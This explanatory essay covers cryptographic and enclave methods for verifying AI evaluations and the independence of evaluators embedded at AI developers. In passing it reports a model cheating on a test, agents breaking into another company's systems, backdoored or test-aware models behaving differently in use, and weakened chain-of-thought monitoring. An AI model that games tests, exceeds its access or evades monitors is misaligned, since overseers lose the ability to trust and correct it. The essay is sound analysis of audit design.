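A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes the contents of a large file without revealing them. Developers usually make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. Changing one weight in a model changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct a model from it. A developer that publishes the fingerprint of its weights therefore can't later present a different model as the same one.

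Test questions need more care because they are easier to guess. Someone who suspected that a test contained a certain question could hash the question and look for a match. The evaluator therefore adds a long random number r to each question q before hashing it:

fingerprint = H(r, q)

The evaluator then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one is left. With 500 questions this takes nine rounds. The final fingerprint commits the evaluator to the whole test. To show later that a particular question was in the original test, the evaluator reveals that question, its random number and at most nine other fingerprints, while the other 499 questions stay secret.

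A developer can commit to a dangerous model as easily as to a safe one, so a commitment doesn't prove anything about what is in the file.

### Proving a computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a model with committed weights gave a certain output, without revealing the weights. If W is the weights, x the input and y the output, the developer publishes a commitment C and proves that it knows some W for which

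Commit(W) = C and F(W, x) = y

where F is the model's computation. Anyone can check the proof without W.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual way to check a computation without repeating it. The developer's software rewrites the model as equations between whole numbers, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum of many terms. The sumcheck procedure verifies such a sum in rounds. In each round, the developer sends a simple polynomial that describes the remaining sum, the checker picks a random number, and both continue with the polynomial's value at that number. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the checker needs a value computed from the weights, which the developer supplies with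 a proof that it fits the commitment.

Cheating almost always fails because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the prover sends a false polynomial, the chance that it matches the true one at the random number is at most d/p. With degree 2 and a prime p near 2^31, this is about one in a billion, and real systems draw from much larger sets of numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error probability of about 1 in 10^31 for one recent system.

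Such a proof can be correct and still leak information about the weights, because the numbers that the prover sends depend on them. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover has to mask these numbers with random values. Sable omits this step, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

### Protected machines

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract. The signed hash is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

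Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs because they simply run the model. But everyone has to trust that the manufacturer designed the hardware well and guarded its keys.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that an enclave alone does not protect both sides' secrets. If the program inside were written to send the evaluator's questions to the developer, the hardware would still run it and sign a valid attestation. The evaluator or someone it trusts therefore has to read the program first.

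### One audit, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that combines commitments with enclaves. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a toxic reply to fewer than 3% of provocative prompts, and an evaluator wants to check this with 500 secret prompts.

The developer first commits to a model by publishing the hash of its weights. The developer can choose which model to commit to, such as the best of ten variants or one it doesn't intend to sell. The user doesn't have to trust anyone yet, because nobody has claimed anything about the model behind the hash.

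The evaluator commits to its prompts and to the program that will grade the replies, but it could still write weak prompts or leak them to the developer. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the evaluator agrees on the test with a regulator, so the user has to trust that at least one of them is competent and honest.

Next, the enclave starts, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation that covers its software and the public key. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation, then encrypt their files with the public key and send them in. The machine's owner could not substitute an ordinary computer to read the files, because it could not produce the manufacturer's signature. The user has to trust the manufacturer and trust that someone competent has read the enclave's published software.

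The enclave decrypts both files and runs the test in a sandbox, which isolates both sides' code from the rest of the system. The evaluator's program might be written to leak the weights, or the developer's to leak the prompts. The main protection is that the enclave releases only one number. A count between 0 and 500 can carry at most log₂(501), or about 9 bits, while a model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits. A full transcript or thousands of repeated tests would leak far more than a single count.

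The enclave then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, say 12 toxic replies out of 500, and publishes it in a public log. A dishonest developer could test ten models and report only the best, or switch off the machine when it expected a bad score. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only stop the service. A log that recorded every start as well as every result would show which tests had no published result, but the user has to trust somebody to watch the log.

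Finally, the user sends a prompt to an enclave that serves the model. The enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash does not match the log. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the score, the prompt and the answer. A user who gets a toxic answer can give this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

This check would be useful, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering under the name Claude Fable 5. But checking the weights is not enough. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic disclosed in Fable's system card that if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier AI, the system would silently give worse answers. The weights would still have matched, so the attestation also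 has to cover the filters and standing instructions around the model to detect such a change.

Users also have to worry about hardware flaws. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by giving a processor false information about where its memory is. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) report, from a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This limitation matters a great deal if the machine is in the developer's building.

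Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. If the results agree, a user needs to trust only one of the manufacturers. But putting the weights and prompts in several enclaves raises the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

### Trials of enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's servers with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), so the prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an ordinary GPU server. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU server's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. The team expected a version with GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

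They also had to store the model's weights with fewer digits to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test instead of 58.9%. Their system can prove that the smaller model came from the larger one, but this doesn't mean the two behave alike.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model from a leading developer. The evaluator tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and the prompts were hidden from Google. *Double Blind Evals* reports that one test ran private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another set of prompts, about harmful content in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided the software. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says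 Google's security and legal staff engaged seriously with unfamiliar infrastructure.

The trial shows that a large developer and a government institute can work this way. It is less reassuring for an evaluator who distrusts Google, because Google supplied the model, the cloud and some of the enclave technology. The trial also used one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report says that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

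### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first general demonstration of proofs for test results. Its largest language model had only 250,000 parameters, and each token took 46 minutes to prove. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

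| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

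The systems ran on different hardware, and FlashProve benefits from a model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Even so, progress has been very fast.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the time and storage the toxicity test would need. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. If each of the 500 prompts and replies filled the maximum of 1,024 tokens, one H100 would need about 78 minutes to prove them all. The proofs would take up 9.4 GB, and checking them would take about 2.4 hours on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. A university could easily afford this much computing. But the 1,024-token limit rules out long agent tasks like the UK institute's Zero Energy test.

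Proving every reply would be much harder to justify, since FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. South and colleagues suggest that a provider answer at once and prove a reply later if someone challenges it. If users challenged a random 1 in 1,000 replies, the proofs would add only 7 to 10% to the provider's GPU time. A provider that used the wrong model for 1% of its replies would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 random challenges. Random challenges work only if the provider cannot predict which replies users will challenge.

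Other researchers check only a sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's intermediate values and then reveals a small selection of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM takes 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's, and the revealed material includes some of the weights, which a closed developer might not accept. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves a sample of the model's layers, and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

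The more awkward problem is that these proofs usually cover a slightly different model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result, so provers replace it with whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version ranks a different next token first than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Consistent with this estimate, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports from the technical documentation that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

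A developer can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg built software to do this for Sable, and it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version with 32 simultaneous users. Two of the three models Solberg tried stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes proving the replies of an ordinary floating-point service, including random sampling and hidden instructions.

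### What a valid score leaves open

If every part of the toxicity audit works, the public has strong evidence that the fingerprinted model gave 12 toxic replies on the fingerprinted test. This doesn't prove the developer's claim that the true rate is less than 3%. Even if the test is a random sample of provocative prompts, 12 toxic replies out of 500 are compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

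A matching fingerprint also does not show that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed any check that they ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, but that software detected the official test and made the cars behave differently during it. A language model that recognizes a test, or has a hidden backdoor, can likewise behave differently in use with the same weights.

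Secrecy can make problems with a test harder to notice. Anthropic discovered from transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated on a web research test. If an enclave releases only a score, nobody can see whether the model cheated, misunderstood the prompts or said that it was being tested. Releasing the transcripts to the evaluator alone would help, but the evaluator would then learn more about the model, and the developer still could not point out faults in the grading.

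Developers can prove results other than test scores. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses, with an estimated proving time of about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a proof that could provide evidence about whether a model was trained on pirated novels. The developer runs a statistical test for signs that the model has seen a passage before, and proves the verdict without revealing the score. The proof shows that the developer ran the test correctly, but the verdict could still be wrong.

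### Whether a secret test can support a public fact

A zero-knowledge proof can let anyone who has the proof and the commitments check the narrow claim about the score without trusting the developer. They do rely on the checking software, but competent people can examine it. For FlashProve, that examination still takes some work. Its designers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, but according to Help Net Security they do not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match.

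With an enclave, the same claim is closer to an attested one, because a hardware manufacturer has in effect vouched for the machine. This is a big improvement on the developer's word if the manufacturer has no stake in the score, and a smaller one if the developer also supplies the enclave.

The claim people care about is that the model seldom gives toxic replies, and the secret test makes that claim hard to check. South and colleagues say that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". A 2.4% rate of toxic replies would be impressive if the prompts were very provocative but alarming if they were innocent, and an outsider cannot tell which kind the evaluator used. The public has to take the evaluator's word about the prompts, so the broader claim is at best attested, however strong the cryptography.

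Hidden test prompts make a single model's score harder to interpret than a comparison between models. If two models are given the same committed test and one produces half as many toxic replies, that is informative even to people who have never seen the prompts, though they still have to trust that neither developer had seen them before the test.

Evaluators could also reveal part of the test after the score is public. A lottery that nobody controls could choose 50 of the 500 prompts to reveal, and anyone could check them against the commitment. If 50 of the 500 were worthless, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the sample contained none of them. The evaluator could then replace the revealed prompts and keep using the rest. This seems a good compromise for toxicity tests, but it would be reckless for a test about making pathogens, where even one revealed question might help someone make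 one.

For dangerous subjects, several evaluators, each with its own secret test, would be better than one. Enclaves make this easier to arrange because developers can no longer object that each new evaluator is another chance for someone to steal the weights, though they can still refuse to load the model.

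## Whether evaluators inside a developer are independent

Enclaves and proofs can protect a test, but to learn why a team restarted a training run, someone has to go inside the company and ask an engineer. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in a developer's offices or on its internal systems. These evaluators can see far more than a customer can, but the developer grants their access and can usually revoke it.

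### Six parts of independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what independence requires: an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Even this minimum is harder to meet than it looks. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture also earns money by helping its clients use Claude. And an evaluator that owns no shares and takes no fee can still lose its access after an unwelcome report. Independence has at least six parts, which a reader can check separately:

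- **Selection:** who chooses the evaluator, and whether the developer can reject members of its team.
- **Payment:** who pays for the work, and whether the evaluator hopes for other business from the developer.
- **Questions:** who decides what the evaluator investigates.
- **Access:** who decides which records, systems and staff the evaluator can reach once the work has begun.
- **Ending:** who can stop the work or decline to renew it.
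- **Publication:** who has to approve the report, what they can remove, and how long they can delay it.

A developer may influence a report without editing it if the evaluator wants to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, makes this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, saying evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had shaped their judgment calls in writing the report.

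### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what such pressure does, and how to reduce it, comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

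Researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers then repeated the readings at a random fifth of the sites. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Audits under the old system were largely unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were more honest at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement came from the terms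 of the work rather than from better auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate change, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from accurate reports, since Gujarat's regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases.

The repeat checks could deter cheating even though they covered only a fifth of the readings. A single falsified reading had a 20% chance of being checked. If an auditor falsified ten, the chance that at least one would be checked was 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But the researchers changed the rules all at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the checks, the payment or the random assignment.

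Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to apply to AI. Developers could pay into a fund, and a body they don't control could hire the evaluators. This would matter most for evaluators that depend on contracts with developers, and less for those that already refuse fees.

Random assignment is harder because only a handful of groups can search a training run for signs of deception, and they use different methods. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could all measure the same pollutants. Still, choosing at random among three competent groups would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, and would keep a harsh report from affecting who gets the work the following year.

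Repeat checks are the hardest to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe into the same chimney and get a number that everyone accepted, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for hidden goals. A second team could still recount the incidents in a sample of an evaluator's transcripts or rerun some of its experiments. Someone could also secretly include a model with a planted fault, as researchers do in auditing games, and see whether the evaluator finds and reports it.

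The fall in pollution in Gujarat may have no counterpart in AI, because it depended on a regulator that received the reports and could punish the plants. A report on a closed model mostly goes to the public. The developer might lose customers or face a new law, but these are slower and less certain than an order to close a plant. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. If they give in to pressure, it will more likely affect what they investigate and how they word their conclusions, and a repeat check could miss both.

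### Promises in September, negotiations in October

On September 12, 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI progress. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the first step in his plan was to embed evaluators, who would publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

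Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers have long given software companies this time, for good reason. But when a model is closed, fixing a failure before it is published can also leave outsiders unable to reproduce it.

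Late in September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means that no court will enforce it. The accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Evaluators responded with a public letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that set minimum conditions, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

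Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. As late as October 5 the companies wanted strict editorial control, but by October 8 Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas for preventing this included having staff watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

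Both companies partly disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A company that can remove passages has considerable control over a report, even without approving the full text.

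A week after October 8, Anthropic published terms that were much closer to Amodei's promise. The reporting may have contributed to the change, or the negotiations may already have been moving toward those terms.

### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

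Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (its internal design) are off limits. The architecture could matter for safety. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitoring that relies on the chain of thought. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

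METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories set in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself. In return, the six researchers work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

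Only METR has these terms, because it is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterward.

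SecureBio is in effect on probation, which creates an awkward incentive because its promotion depends on the company whose work it is reviewing. Anthropic has a fair reason to be careful with groups it doesn't know well, particularly on bioweapons. But a new evaluator is also the most likely to raise an unfamiliar criticism, and for now it can't publish that criticism without permission.

### The terms at OpenAI

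OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Each organization has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They investigate subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
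- **METR** looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second study, of the monitors themselves.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
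- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internals of models, monitors training runs and helps find the causes of unwanted behavior.

Goodfire is the least like an independent verifier. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The blog also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but readers can't count on having such evidence for every evaluator.

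Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. If the logs are missing or Apollo has no access to them, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

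This rule has some merit, since the engineer may be wrong or may be repeating office gossip, and an evaluator should try to confirm a serious accusation anyway. But the rule gives OpenAI the final say on anything that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI attests to the story, the public is back to relying on the developer's word.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the conditions its staff accepted. OpenAI must approve each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The pilot covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish any results about such models. Those results will go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's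 board. People other than OpenAI's managers will therefore receive the full results, but the committee is still part of the organization under review.

The table compares the main arrangements on the six parts of independence.

| Part | METR at Anthropic | The four organizations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and approves each of Transluce's staff |
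| Payment | METR's general policy is to take no fee from developers for evaluations | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Questions | METR can assess risks, incidents and company practices | OpenAI and each organization agree on a scope beforehand |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams, with listed exceptions | Selected models, records and staff, and OpenAI rules on further requests |
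| Ending | Anthropic can end the arrangement, since no law requires it | Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, and OpenAI decides whether to renew |
| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in defined categories | Redactions and possible delays, with further limits for Apollo and Transluce |

METR can look into almost anything related to risk at Anthropic but only one training run at OpenAI. Its skill and reputation are the same in both places, so the difference must come mainly from what each developer was willing to accept. Neither company has adopted any of the changes that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. Each picked its own evaluators, no central fund pays them, and nobody repeats a random sample of their work.

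### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each of them different terms. (The magazine discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The article also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

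As thezvi notes, none of the four narrowly scoped projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which METR can do at Anthropic. An evaluator could find that a model behaves well without learning that managers had skipped tests they had promised to run.

Other critics focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with people on an approved list, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who gets in touch. An employee with a complaint about the company would probably hesitate to contact Apollo under those terms. None of the evaluators can read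 OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to its most sensitive tools and models. This is largely true, and the access is greater than any outsider had at OpenAI a year earlier. The company also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though it can still withhold it for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. An outsider who has not seen a document will have trouble telling why it was withheld.

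OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the stated grounds involved inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. thezvi takes no view on whether the dismissals were justified, and public evidence doesn't settle the question. A company can use a confidentiality rule against people who embarrassed it as well as people who leaked secrets.

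Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, who can't measure what people decide not to say. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that developers shouldn't be left to supervise themselves. Korbak later called Altman's phrase about employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. All three researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also knew the negotiations from the inside.

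In early December Apollo became part of the disagreement when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", in the wording of EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

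The two accounts may both be true, because even the largest run of its kind is only one part of one model's training. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge who is being unreasonable. But Apollo's four claims cover testing and internal use as well as training. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

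To OpenAI's credit, its agreement lets Apollo explain its working conditions and their limits to the public, which is why Meinke could complain. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. But being allowed to disclose the limits doesn't remove them. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and on the published terms neither is Apollo's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

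### Six people and the bank examiners

METR's terms at Anthropic are better, but six people can read only a limited number of transcripts. At ten minutes each, they would need a little under two weeks of full-time work to read the 2,400 or so conversations in Anthropic's main audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and about nine months to read OpenAI's 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Evaluators therefore have to read samples or rely on AI models to do most of the reading. If those models come from the developer under investigation, the evaluators depend on it in another way.

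Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell welcomes the access but thinks six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This seems right if "audit" means checking everything. Six people could still do a good job on three or four well-chosen questions, as long as they report what they didn't look at.

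Krell also thinks Anthropic chose the wrong comparison. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, and an examiner on site is more likely to notice a dangerous one in time. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, and on the six parts of independence, most of the differences count against it.

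In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency employs the resident examiners at the largest national banks and chooses which ones to send. Banks fund this through fees that the agency sets, so an examiner's salary doesn't depend on pleasing any one bank. The same was true of the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't make them leave. If they find something dangerous, the agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its executives.

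METR has none of these powers. If an Anthropic manager refused to answer a question, METR could mention it in a report. A lawsuit may be the closest thing to a bank regulator's power over an AI developer, since a court can order a company to hand over its records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

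METR has more freedom to publish its findings than a bank examiner does. Bank examination reports are confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish them. Confidentiality makes sense for banks because a bad report could start a run and the regulator can act on it in private. It would make much less sense for METR, whose only real means of influence is telling people what it found.

Legal powers also don't guarantee that examiners succeed. The Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on bets that the examiners had largely missed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. Examiners had seen many of its problems, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Regulators also rotate examiners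 between banks because people who spend years at one bank may come to see things as its staff do. An evaluator who works inside an AI company, is friendly with its staff and shares their research interests is at least as likely to adopt their views.

### A few evaluators or many

Suppose a developer can manage only a limited number of evaluators and has to choose between one embedded team and ten outsiders with API accounts. If the embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault and each outsider, searching independently, has a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one outsider finds it (1 − 0.9^10). The outsiders would then do slightly better than the embedded team, with much less risk to the developer's secrets. But if the only evidence of the fault is in the training records, which they can't see through the API, no number of outsiders could find it.

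Which evaluators are better suited to checking a claim depends on the claim. Many evaluators with little access are better at finding unusual prompts that break a model's safeguards, because they try a wider variety of approaches. Checking a claim that training did not encourage deception requires someone inside the developer. An embedded team that discovers a type of failure in the developer's records could also describe it in general terms, and outsiders could then look for it in the public model without having to trust the team.

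Relying on one embedded team also means that nobody is in a position to notice if it goes easy on the developer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any one team would play down a bad finding. If two teams decided independently, the chance that both would do so would be 4%. In practice it would be higher, because both teams want the same developer to invite them back. Who selects the teams therefore matters even when their members are honest, because a second team that the developer didn't choose would be much less likely to share the first team's reasons to go easy on the developer.

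OpenAI has four organizations in its offices, but they have different assignments, so most findings will still be observed by only one of them. METR and Apollo come closest to overlapping, since both have access to the same large training run. If OpenAI let each of them recheck a random fifth of the other's findings from that run, it would have something like Gujarat's repeat checks, at little extra risk to its secrets because both teams already work in its offices.

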